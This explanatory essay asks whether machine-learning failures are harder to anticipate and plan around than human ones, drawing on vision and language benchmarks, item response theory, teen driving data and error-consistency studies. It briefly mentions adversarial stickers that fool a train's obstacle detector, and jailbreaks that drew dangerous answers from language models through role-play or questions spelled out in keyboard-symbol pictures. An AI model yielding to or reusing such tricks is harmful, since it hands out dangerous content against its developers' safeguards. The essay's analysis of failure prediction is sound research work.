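# Are AI failures harder to anticipate and plan around than human ones?

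## What is the claim about machine and human failures?

A common claim in AI safety is that the mistakes of machine-learning systems are harder to anticipate and plan around than those of the people whose work they take over, especially when a system receives an input unlike the examples it learned from. Developers build these systems by fitting computer programs to large numbers of examples instead of writing out every rule. Such systems include image classifiers, the obstacle detectors on driverless trains, and large language models, which produce the text in chatbots and coding assistants.

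The argument matters in practice because an organisation that hands a person's job to a machine may well keep the checks it designed for the person. Those checks will work if the machine fails in roughly the same situations as the person did, but may do very little if it fails in different ones.

### Training distributions and unfamiliar inputs

A system's *training distribution* is the range and frequency of the examples its developers trained it on. An input or situation is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it differs from the training distribution in a way that matters to the task. The definition counts only differences that matter because every new photograph differs from every old one in some way, and most of those differences are harmless.

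AI models can fail when a picture is changed in a way that matters to the task, such as a rabbit given four ears when the task is to count them. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, each with an ordinary picture and an edited one that showed the wrong number of some familiar part. They asked 16 vision-language models, which take in images and text together, to count that part. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores are majority votes among 25 annotators per image, so a single person would probably do a little worse. The models ran with their reasoning modes off in the main test, but switching reasoning on for four of them added only 3.8 points on the edited images. In an earlier test, *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues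 (2025) found a steeper fall, from 100% on unaltered images to 17.05% on pictures such as five-legged dogs and shoe logos with an extra stripe.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, three days after he arrived, so there is no trick. Nine language models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly. The pattern was reversed for 100 people, who answered 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. The people had no time limit, but none of the models used an extended-reasoning mode, so the same models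 might do better with one.

Whether an unfamiliar input causes a failure also depends on the tools the model has. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five language models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of five obscure programming languages, even with a few rounds of feedback on failed attempts. Later that year, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run code repeatedly, on four of those languages, which were still just as uncommon. GPT-5.4, which had also taken part in the first test, averaged 99.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. In the two languages where writing code directly is most error-prone, the agents often wrote Python programs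 that generated the obscure code.

### Three ways to leave the distribution

An AI system can fail when conditions change, even if the task stays the same. The standard example is in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which shows image-recognition systems that identify cows correctly in alpine pastures but miss or misclassify them on a beach. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine learning, explains the error as a shortcut. Photos of cows usually include grass, so the system learns to treat grass as evidence of a cow. A designer who knows that conditions will change, such as from summer to winter or from one hospital's scanner to another's, can collect examples from the new conditions and test the system on them beforehand.

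Rare combinations are harder to prepare for in this way. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who asks about a new drug in a new patient population, which departs from the training data in several ways at once. The four-eared rabbit is arguably a combination too, since rabbits, ears and the number four are all familiar separately. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible combinations. Ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion, more than any test set will cover.

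The remaining case is an input that an adversary has chosen because it causes a failure. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train that stops because its vision model mistakes a sticker on a station platform for an obstacle. A good record offers little assurance against such attacks, because a model that is right 99.99% of the time on ordinary inputs can be wrong most of the time when an attacker searches for the rare inputs it gets wrong.

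### Why the term fits people awkwardly

People have no finite, recorded training set, so we can't say that they fail outside their training distribution as models do. A person's experience has no fixed end, mixes instruction with everything else in life, and leaves no searchable record. In the riddle experiment, for example, Fascendini and colleagues checked whether the models had met the riddles before by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. For the human participants, the researchers could do little more than drop trials in which the person was already familiar with the riddle, which removed 8 of 600.

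Unfamiliarity also seems to affect people differently. Presumably hardly any of the annotators had seen a rabbit with four ears, and they counted the ears anyway. So the fact that something is unlike anything a person has met is a poor guide to whether they will fail at it, unless we can also say which differences matter to people.

The term is also harder to apply to machines than its definition suggests. Developers of the leading models seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have to guess what it contains. Sharma and Chopra used counts of public code repositories to infer that the programming languages they studied were rare in training. The counts were 340 to more than 60,000 times lower than for Python. Developers also train current models in several stages, and Wang and colleagues point out that an input can be familiar from one stage and unfamiliar from another. When a coding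 request comes in an odd format, a model may have the relevant knowledge from its first, broad stage of training and still fail because its later training in following instructions didn't prepare it for that format. Even so, a developer can consult the record of a model's training, while no such record exists for a surgeon.

### The argument, step by step

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

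1. People share a *learning curve*, a rough order in which they acquire skills. Someone who performs well at one task can therefore usually manage the easier tasks that come before it.
2. People have catalogued human errors. Long experience and formal study have identified many human *failure modes*, meaning recurring ways of going wrong, along with the conditions that make them more likely.
3. Institutions accommodate those errors, through devices such as second readers, rest breaks and rights of appeal.
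4. Machines lack all three. They acquire abilities in a different order, nobody has a comparable catalogue of their failure modes, and the institutions they enter grew up around human mistakes.
5. Machine failures are therefore harder to anticipate and plan around than human ones.

The conclusion compares machines with people, so it depends equally on facts about both. If human errors were poorly understood, the argument would be weaker even if every statement about machines were true.

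The claim also combines two ideas, that AI failures are harder to anticipate and that they are harder to plan around, and the first can be true without the second. *Planning for Mistakes* accepts that designers often cannot anticipate a model's specific mistakes, and recommends treating the model as an unreliable component whose every output might be wrong. The chapter then shows how much designers can still plan. A driverless train can run on fenced track, with platform doors that open only when a train is present and pressure sensors that detect a trapped passenger when the vision model does not. Designers can take these measures without knowing which image the model will misread. The difficulty of anticipating failures therefore doesn't by itself show that they are hard to plan around, and that inference looks weakest where physical barriers can prevent harm.

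### Who has made the argument

No single essay sets out all the premises, but three well-known writings cover most of them. The premise about learning curves comes mainly from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), Brooks argued that people see a machine perform one task and credit it with the general competence a person would need for that task. A person who labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy can also say where the baby is, and would immediately spot a grotesque collage of baby parts. The labelling software of the time could produce the same caption but do neither. These examples are dated, since current models can answer questions about a photograph as well as caption it, but *CounterCount* shows a similar pattern, in which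 a model that can recognise a rabbit cannot be relied on to count its ears.

In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Alyssa Vance argued that AI researchers measure average performance, while many jobs require a very good worst case. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in ten billion decisions. Vance made similar estimates for pilots (one in a billion) and cosmetic surgeons (roughly one in 60 million). By comparison, a research group working specifically on worst-case behaviour had reached about 99.997% reliability in text generation, or three failures in 100,000. Vance worried that engineering would produce systems that are almost always safe but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody had anticipated.

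Vance called the figures rough, and they are. One reader replied that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most bad decisions with the next one. At one such decision per mile, the human failure rate becomes one in 100 million, which is still about 3,000 times better than the text model's. The larger problem is that Vance compares driving deaths with faulty outputs, when most faulty outputs, like most driving errors, kill nobody. Other readers credited road and vehicle engineers with part of the human record, or observed that jobs have evolved around the mistakes people make. If they are right, Vance's numbers reflect a century of guard rails and traffic law as well as the drivers themselves, and are better evidence that institutions accommodate human error than that people are reliable by themselves. Vance also wrote before self-driving cars had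 the record on public roads that they have now.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (January 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe four patterns in human error. People tend to err at the edges of their knowledge. Their mistakes cluster, so one mistake in calculus suggests more in calculus. They make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often admit ignorance when they are likely to be wrong. Society has built safeguards around these patterns. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff mark the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Schneier and Sanders say that language models, by contrast, err at seemingly random points across all subjects and sound equally confident when right and when absurdly wrong.

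The essay describes the models of early 2025 and relies on examples rather than measurements. Schneier and Sanders also qualified their thesis, noting that models, like respondents to opinion polls, give different answers when the wording of a question changes. Models favour common answers over rarer correct ones, much as people reach for whatever comes to mind first, and they lose track of material in the middle of long documents. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, would also work on a person. One group got dangerous answers by spelling out the question in pictures made of keyboard symbols, which would not work on a person.

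### More frequent, different, or less predictable?

People in this debate often make three separate claims together: that machine errors are more frequent than human ones, that they are different in kind, and that they are less predictable. Schneier and Sanders said the difference lies in the "weirdness" of AI mistakes, not their frequency or severity. But "weirdness" covers both unfamiliar kinds of error and unpredictable errors, and the experiments above suggest that these can occur separately.

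Across both sets of riddles, the models averaged 67.9% and the people 65.8%, so errors were about equally frequent, but the models did badly where the people did well. The models' errors were still far from random. When a model got an altered riddle wrong, 90.8% of the time it had looked for a trick that was not there. In *CounterCount*, 77% of the errors on edited images gave the usual number, such as two ears for a rabbit. People would be unlikely to make that mistake so often, so it may look bizarre to a newcomer, but someone who has read the study can guess what the mistake will be.

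How often models fail is a separate question, because researchers often build tests to find failures. In *SABRE*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated images that conflict with ordinary expectations, discarded every item that one model answered correctly, and had people check the rest. Six models then scored an average of 22.6%. This is good evidence that the models share a weakness, but it provides almost no evidence of how often they err on the images users send them.

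Engineers who study reliability draw similar distinctions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency between repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and the severity of failures. It uses "predictability" to mean whether the system can recognise that it is likely to fail. This is close to the admitted ignorance on Schneier and Sanders's list, but narrower than whether an outside observer can anticipate the failure.

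### Rates and cases

*Rate-level prediction* means knowing how often a kind of error will occur across many cases, while *case-level prediction* means knowing whether this person or system will fail on this particular case. Vance's estimates are all rates. The marks of human error also help with case-level prediction, since a colleague who says "I don't know" is warning about one particular answer.

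A system with a high accuracy rate can still fail every time on one kind of case. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the hypothetical example of an obstacle detector that is 99.99% accurate but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. If wheelchair users appear in one of every 10,000 images, a detector that misses all of them and makes no other errors will be 99.99% accurate. That figure is correct, but it doesn't show how well the detector works for wheelchair users. But someone who knows that the detector misses wheelchair users can predict the failure every time.

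Rates for narrower groups fall between the two levels and are a better guide to individual cases than an overall rate. In *CounterCount* the models were right on 82% of the edited images of housing and 20% of those of insects and other bugs. They were also much more likely to give the usual count when the editors had removed a part than when they had added one. A person who knows these figures still can't say for certain whether a model will miscount the legs on a particular beetle, but can make a much better prediction than someone who knows only the overall average of 49.5%.

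A warning system can score well by recognizing which tasks are hard, even if it can't predict which runs of a given task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines tools that try to forecast when an AI agent will fail at a long task. A common score for such tools is the chance that the tool rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks equally often, and fails at one of them 90% of the time and at the other 10% of the time. A tool that rates risk only by which task the agent is attempting will score 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, yet it cannot distinguish failing runs from successful ones within either task. Such a tool could help a manager decide which tasks to give the agent, but not when to stop a run.

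## Why does one human performance tell us what else a person can do?

A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour, but a candidate who passes may drive for decades on roads the examiner has never seen. Employers and medical schools also make predictions about people from small samples of their work. According to the first premise of the argument, these predictions are reasonable because people share a learning curve, so someone who can do a hard task can usually do the easier ones too. Researchers can test this premise by studying only people.

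### A simple model of ability and difficulty

Exam designers have a mathematical version of the premise called *item response theory*. They use it to estimate, from a set of answers, how able each person is and how hard each question (or "item") is. In its simplest form every person has one number for ability, every question has one number for difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

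P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If a person's ability is 2 above the difficulty of the question, their chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. The chance is 50% if ability and difficulty are equal, and 12% if ability is 2 below difficulty.

Those three figures show why failing an easy question should lower our estimate of a candidate's ability more than failing a hard one. Suppose a candidate is either strong (ability 2) or weak (ability 0), and the examiner has no idea which.

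| | Strong candidate fails | Weak candidate fails | Odds that someone who fails is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question (difficulty 0) | 12% | 50% | 4.2 to 1 |
| Hard question (difficulty 2) | 50% | 88% | 1.8 to 1 |

The examiner should be 81% confident that the candidate is weak after a failure on the easy question, but only 64% confident after a failure on the hard one. The odds that a candidate who fails is weak rise towards exp(2), or 7.4 to 1, for even easier questions and approach 1 to 1 for very hard ones, because nearly everybody fails those. Successes follow the reverse pattern. The odds that a candidate is strong are 4.2 to 1 if they solve the hard question and only 1.8 to 1 if they solve the easy one.

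People seem to reason roughly this way about each other. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked 222 participants to predict whether a randomly chosen person would solve various school maths problems. For each extra percentage point of people who had got a problem wrong, the participants' estimate of success fell by about 0.65 points. A perfect forecaster's estimate would have fallen by a full point, so the participants' estimates moved in the right direction but understated the gap between easy and hard problems. Other participants, who predicted an AI system's answers, also relied on what people find difficult.

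The simple model gives each person only one number, so it assumes that a person who is better than another at one task is better at all of them, and that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for everyone. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

### Do people acquire skills in a common order?

Part of the evidence comes from correlations. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in classics also tended to do well in French and mathematics, and even at telling musical pitches apart. Psychologists have since found positive correlations among nearly all tests of mental ability, including tests with little obvious content in common.

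These correlations are useful, but predictions based on them will often be wrong. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.5 and scores on both follow a bell curve. Someone who scores above the median on one then has a two-in-three chance of scoring above the median on the other, compared with one in two if the tests were unrelated. That would help an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, but it would often mislead one judging a single person.

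Correlations also can't show that people learn things in a particular order. Watching people learn gives better evidence of that. Many young children can count aloud before they understand numbers as quantities, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. They usually learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three", often months apart, before they grasp that counting gives the size of any collection. An adult who knows this sequence can infer much more from a child who hands over exactly three blocks when asked than from one who recites the numbers up to ten.

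### New drivers and graduated licences

Learning to drive is a more practical test, because governments have records of millions of new drivers and have written laws for them. Under *graduated driver licensing*, new drivers first drive under supervision, then get an intermediate licence that limits driving in risky conditions, and finally receive a full licence. New Zealand introduced this system in 1987, and every US state now has some version of it.

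The case for such laws begins with how quickly new drivers improve. Foss, Martell and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics*, compared monthly crash records for young drivers in North Carolina, Nova Scotia and the Australian state of Victoria. On a scale where the worst month is 1, the North Carolina rate closely followed this formula:

crash rate = 1.224 × (months licensed)^−0.273

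The crash rate falls by about 17% each time a driver's experience doubles, since 2^−0.273 is about 0.83. It is 17% lower in month 4 than in month 2, and 17% lower again in month 8. The equivalent figures were 17% in Nova Scotia and 19% in Victoria, so the curves were similar in all three places despite their different roads and licensing rules. Psychologists find curves of this shape when people practise many kinds of tasks.

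Some of the improvement might come from growing up. *Young Driver Crash Rates in New Jersey* (Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2014) partly separates age from experience, using the licence and crash records of 410,230 people who began driving between 17 and 20. In the first month on an intermediate licence, 229 in every 10,000 drivers crashed. The rate fell to 169 by the sixth month, 140 by the twelfth and 98 by the twenty-fourth. Among drivers who had just turned 18, the rate was 212 for those in their first month and 141 for those with a year's experience. People who get a licence late may differ in other ways, such as income, but a gap of a third between drivers of the same age suggests that experience matters a good deal.

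Some researchers doubt that this is a learning curve. Researchers in Virginia put recording devices in the cars of 90 teenagers. *Teens' Crash Risk Rises Right After Licensing* (Sparks, 2018) reports that the teenagers were eight times more likely to crash or nearly crash in their first three months with a licence than in their last three months as learners. The rate did not fall over the first year, according to *Teen Crash Risk Highest First 3 Months After Getting License* (Insurance Journal, 2018), and the researchers thought this was hard to reconcile with learning from experience. The psychologist Jessica Hafetz Mirman told Medical Xpress (2019) that an abrupt change in risk fits the existing data better than a gradual one.

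The sudden jump at licensing is well established, but I​t is less clear that nothing improves afterwards.

A study of ninety teenagers will include few crashes, so it could easily miss a decline that shows up in the records of several hundred thousand drivers. Those records count crashes per driver, not per mile. New drivers probably drive more as the months pass, and if so, their risk per mile falls even faster than the records show.

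The curve explains why the restrictions come early and are temporary, and other records explain why they cover passengers and night driving. In New Jersey, drivers on an intermediate licence may carry only one passenger unless a parent is in the car, and may not drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. or use a phone. Weast reports in *Teenagers*, a summary for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, that passengers increase the crash risk of teenage drivers but reduce it for drivers over 30. In 2024, 35% of teenage driving deaths in the United States happened between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. The institute therefore recommends a night restriction from 8 p.m. and a ban on all teenage passengers. Northern Ireland's scheme, which began in October 2026, is milder. 4ni's *Assembly Approves Graduated Driver Licensing For October Rollout* (2026) describes a six-month minimum learning period and limits on the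 passengers that new drivers under 24 may carry at night.

Systematic reviews mostly find that graduated driver licensing laws reduce crashes among the youngest drivers. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011), in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, reviewed 34 studies and found reductions in every place studied. In the five studies with comparable figures for 16-year-olds, the median fall in the first year was 15.5% (range 8% to 27%). None of this evidence comes from randomised trials. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of reviews, also lists a 1999 review that found no reduction.

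The benefit of graduated licensing shrinks with age. *Graduated driver licensing and motor vehicle crashes involving teenage drivers* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) pooled earlier evaluations and found that rates of crashes causing injury or death were 22% lower at 16, 6% lower at 17 and unchanged at 18. *Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes*, which covers all US states from 1986 to 2007, found that under the stronger laws fatal crashes were 26% lower among 16-year-olds but 12% higher among 18-year-olds, with no clear change for ages 16 to 19 combined. Weast reports that the most recent work finds no increase among older teenagers.

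The lack of a clear gain at 18 suggests that the restrictions work mostly by keeping novices out of dangerous situations, or off the road, during the worst months. If they mainly made people better drivers, the benefit should last after the restrictions end. New Jersey records also support this explanation. Drivers who moved to a full licence as soon as they could, in their thirteenth month, had a crash rate 24% higher that month than those who kept the intermediate one. The causes are uncertain, since people who are about to drive more may be more likely to upgrade.

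Nobody knows exactly which parts of the package work, either. NHTSA's *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2015), from the US road safety agency, linked a limit of one teenage passenger to 20% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers carrying passengers. It found no reliable effect from night restrictions that start at midnight, although few studies had isolated their effect. But NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) attributes a 10% fall in fatal night-time crashes among 16- and 17-year-olds to night restrictions.

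Legislators planned around novice drivers using a predicted crash rate and a rough idea of the risky conditions. They didn't need to know which teenager would crash, or what new drivers learn in their first year that makes them safer.

### Where the inference fails among people

New drivers also show how one performance can mislead. Everyone in the North Carolina crash data had held a learner's licence for at least a year, and many crashed soon after they began to drive alone. Foss and colleagues suggest that teenagers cannot learn to regulate themselves, or to manage a car full of friends, while a parent sits beside them. A supervised drive may therefore be good evidence of someone's ability but a poor guide to how they will drive alone.

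Skills also transfer badly between tasks that look alike. Around 1980, the psychologist Anders Ericsson and colleagues trained a student to repeat strings of digits from memory. After more than 200 hours of practice, he could repeat about 80 digits, up from seven at the start, but when the researchers switched to consonants, he could remember only about six. He had learned to encode digits as running times and dates, which didn't help with letters, so his digit score would have misled anyone who took it as a measure of his general memory.

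Other people have uneven abilities without any special training. Someone with dyslexia may struggle to read a paragraph aloud but easily understand its ideas. If an examiner treats reading as an easy item that comes before everything else, the arithmetic in the table above will produce a confident but wrong verdict.

The order of difficulty can depend on culture and schooling too. In the 1980s, Terezinha Nunes Carraher and colleagues studied five children who sold goods in Brazilian street markets. The children got 98% of calculations right when a customer asked for a price, but only 37% when a formal test gave them the same kind of arithmetic as bare sums. A teacher who saw only the test might conclude that they couldn't multiply. Similarly, Dreyfuss and Raux describe a listener who takes a foreign speaker's basic grammar mistakes as a sign of poor education, although the mistakes are basic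 only for people who grew up with the language.

Experts are often poor judges of what beginners find hard, even within their own culture. People who know something struggle to imagine not knowing it, which psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. In a study by Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger, high-school teachers tended to rank algebra word problems as harder than the equivalent equations, although students had solved more of the word problems. Road safety researchers may have the same trouble. Foss and colleagues were surprised by how much new drivers still had to learn about "seemingly straightforward" manoeuvres. Over the first three years of driving, crashes fell especially fast for left turns, which cross oncoming traffic in the United States, and for pulling out of driveways. Rear-end collisions fell more slowly, perhaps because following too closely reflects driving style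 more than a gap in knowledge.

These failures narrow the premise without refuting it. One performance is a decent guide to similar tasks, done in similar conditions by people with a similar background. It is a better guide if someone has measured the tasks' order of difficulty from beginners' results, because an expert may guess that order wrong.

### Do human exams measure the same thing in a machine?

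Language models now pass many exams designed for people, including medical licensing exams. Whether we can infer the same abilities from a model's pass as from a person's depends on how much that inference relies on the answers themselves and how much on knowing that a person gave them.

The inference from one performance to other abilities seems to depend a good deal on the person's background. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) points out that candidates sit medical board exams at the end of medical school, so a pass comes with years of training that the exam never tests. Examiners don't need to ask whether a candidate can tell a frightened patient from a calm one, because someone who can answer the written questions almost certainly can. A machine may have learned to answer the questions without acquiring the other skills that come with medical training.

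Psychologists address this problem with a standard called *measurement invariance*, which *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies to AI. A test meets the standard if its items measure the same thing in the same way across groups. In the simple model above, this means that a question must be equally difficult for people and AI. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0 for people but −3 for a language model, because its training data contained near-copies of the question. If the language model has an ability of 0, it will answer correctly 95% of the time, and anyone who assumes the human difficulty will estimate its ability at about 3.

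Mitchell gives several reasons to distrust human exams as tests of machines, including such leaked questions and shortcuts that produce right answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell's group tested three leading 2025 models on visual puzzles, given to the models as grids of numbers, and asked for the rule behind each answer. When they solved a puzzle, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Two test-takers with the same score could therefore differ in how well they handle a new version of the puzzle.

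Direct evidence against invariance comes mostly from questionnaires on personality and attitudes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dorner and colleagues in which three language models took a standard personality test. The models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and their answers did not group into the five traits that the test finds in people. This result may not carry over to a bar exam, which has right answers, unlike a personality test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also notes that a poor fit may reflect an unsuitable method, and recommends redesigning the tests before giving up on the trait.

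Research on exam questions gives a more mixed picture. Test designers would like to use language models in place of students to estimate how hard new questions are. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the order of difficulty found with human test-takers, though how much varies widely between subjects and tests. The models are worse at estimating how hard each question is. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty. In another case the typical error was 1.90, on questions whose difficulties ranged from −2 to 2. In the simple model, an error that large turns a 50% chance of success into 87%.

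An exam could still help an employer choose between models even if it measures something different in them than in people. The employer would need evidence that models with higher marks also do the job better. That evidence has to come from models at work, because the existing evidence linking exam marks to job performance comes from people who went through the training.

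## Do machines fail on the same cases as people?

A machine can be as accurate as the person it replaces and still fail on different cases, just as two students can get the same exam mark but miss different questions. Some of the machine's failures may therefore be on cases that nobody thought to check.

### Measuring whether errors coincide

Researchers measure the overlap with a statistic called *error consistency*. It compares two observers, who may be people or machines, on the same items, and counts only whether each answer was right or wrong:

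κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both observers got right or both got wrong. Expected agreement is the share we would see if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same items. Negative values mean they tend to fail on different items.

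Suppose two observers each label 80% of a set of images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the images (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so expected agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. For 100 images, the difference looks like this:

| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 64 | 32 | 4 |
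| κ = 0.5 | 72 | 16 | 12 |

When the first observer fails, the second also fails 12 times out of 20, compared with 4 times out of 20 if their errors were unrelated. So a high κ helps predict failures on individual cases, because when one observer fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for equally accurate observers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if the remaining answers were independent. In the example, the second observer copies half the time and otherwise fails at the usual rate of 20%, so when the first observer fails, the second has a 60% chance of failing too (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2).

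κ is harder to interpret when one observer is much more accurate. Suppose a person labels 75% of the images correctly and a model 95%. Even if the model fails only on images that the person also gets wrong, κ can't exceed 0.27, because the person makes many errors that the model doesn't make at all. If the model is perfect, κ is 0. A low κ can therefore mean that the model is simply better than the person.

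### Twenty years of practice at seeing, or a million photographs

The measure comes from *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which compared people with 16 image-recognition networks of the time. In the largest experiment, ten people and the networks labelled 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories.

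The average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07, barely above chance, between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. If two observers were each 80% accurate, a κ of 0.33 would mean that when one failed on a case, the other had about a 46% chance of failing too, up from 20% overall. With a κ of 0.07, that chance would be only about 25%.

The networks agreed much more with each other. ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. More accurate networks did not make errors that were more like people's on these pictures or on line drawings, though they did on silhouettes.

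People were more accurate than the networks on all three kinds of altered image, which would have lowered κ even if both had similar weaknesses. Klein and colleagues therefore returned to a larger set of experiments from the same line of research, covering 52 models, and calculated margins of error. People still agreed with each other more than models agreed with people. But the margins were too wide to rank most of the models, so claims that one network sees more like a person than another need some caution.

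Some later models' errors overlapped more with people's. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned image generators into classifiers. They added noise to a picture, had the generator reconstruct it as a dog, a clock and so on, and chose the label whose reconstruction was closest to the original. Across 17 sets of altered images, the generator Imagen reached a κ of 0.31 with people, compared with 0.21 for a standard ResNet-50. A very large conventional classifier was more accurate than Imagen (80% to 71%) but had a lower κ (0.26). Imagen's agreement with people was still well below people's agreement with each other.

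By 2025, the best models had overtaken people at recognising some heavily distorted images. For *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even in the huge collections of web images now used for training. One covers the picture with geometric shapes, and another rebuilds it from small tiles of other photographs. Nineteen people each labelled 600 images in a laboratory. The best model's average accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. On images covered with geometric shapes, the best model scored 81.0% and the best person 40.4%, but the best person did slightly better on the tiled images.

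The models' errors still differed from people's. The main text of *LAION-C* puts κ between models and people at 0 to 0.4, and its appendix at 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become better without becoming more human-like, and suspect that they identify some hidden objects from bits of background. This is plausible, but each participant saw different images, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed. Unequal accuracy also limits κ, to about 0.6 if one observer scores 67.5% and the other 47%.

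Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, make the comparison with human agreement directly, using human results from earlier experiments. People have no training set against which to judge whether an image is unfamiliar, so the researchers graded images by how hard people found them. For each type and strength of distortion, they calculated how far human accuracy fell below its level on undistorted images, relative to the normal spread of scores on those images. This produced four groups of images: about as easy as undistorted ones, moderately hard, very hard, and so degraded that people were guessing. They excluded the last group when they ranked the models.

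On both moderately hard and very hard images, none of the 31 models agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. If one person misread an image, another person was more likely to misread it too than any model was. Some models that matched people fairly well on moderately hard images matched them less well on harder ones. Older convolutional networks, the type that Geirhos and colleagues tested, had a κ near zero with people on very blurred or noisy images.

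Xu and colleagues also measured whether two observers who both mislabel an image choose the same wrong label, which κ does not measure. On moderately hard images, several models came close to people on this measure. So when a model and a person both misread a picture, they may well mistake it for the same thing, even though they often misread different pictures.

As the images got harder, people's failures also became less predictable from one another's. People tended to fail on the same moderately hard images, probably because a little damage makes some pictures ambiguous, but on very hard images failure depended more on the individual. This weakens the contrast between people and machines in the conditions that matter most to the argument, because knowing how one person fails helps less when the situation is very unfamiliar to everyone. However, only four people saw each condition, and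 the study tested image classifiers and early systems that match pictures with text, not current general-purpose models.

### Simple tasks for current models

The most detailed comparison for current models is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which a team from Google and Google DeepMind tested 18 models on tasks that most people can do in about a minute. One task is to look at some coffee mugs and count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

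The researchers began with elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, sorted them into types, and wrote new prompts of each type. They then filtered the prompts in several steps.

1. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five leading models failed it at least once in four attempts. The task also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and failure had to look absurd for such a capable model.
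2. They rewrote each prompt several times, changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of the picture while keeping the logic and difficulty the same. Each new version also had to defeat at least one model, this time from a panel of seven.
3. Four people tried each original prompt without a calculator, web search or other tools. The researchers dropped it, along with its variants, unless at least three of the four solved it.
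4. They removed ambiguous or faulty items and kept four versions of each task.

This left 136 families of four near-identical prompts, or 544 in all, spread over 20 categories. Each model answered every prompt six times, also without tools.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The top five models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single attempts, while individual people got 90.8% of the original prompts in the final set right. The models did better even though the prompts had been filtered to make models fail. The comparison is rough because the people did not see the variants.

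Kelly and colleagues also used a much harsher measure, the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it makes four attempts at each of the four prompts in a family. A model that gets three prompts right every time and the fourth right in five of six attempts scores only 33% for that family, because four attempts drawn at random from those six include the failure two-thirds of the time.

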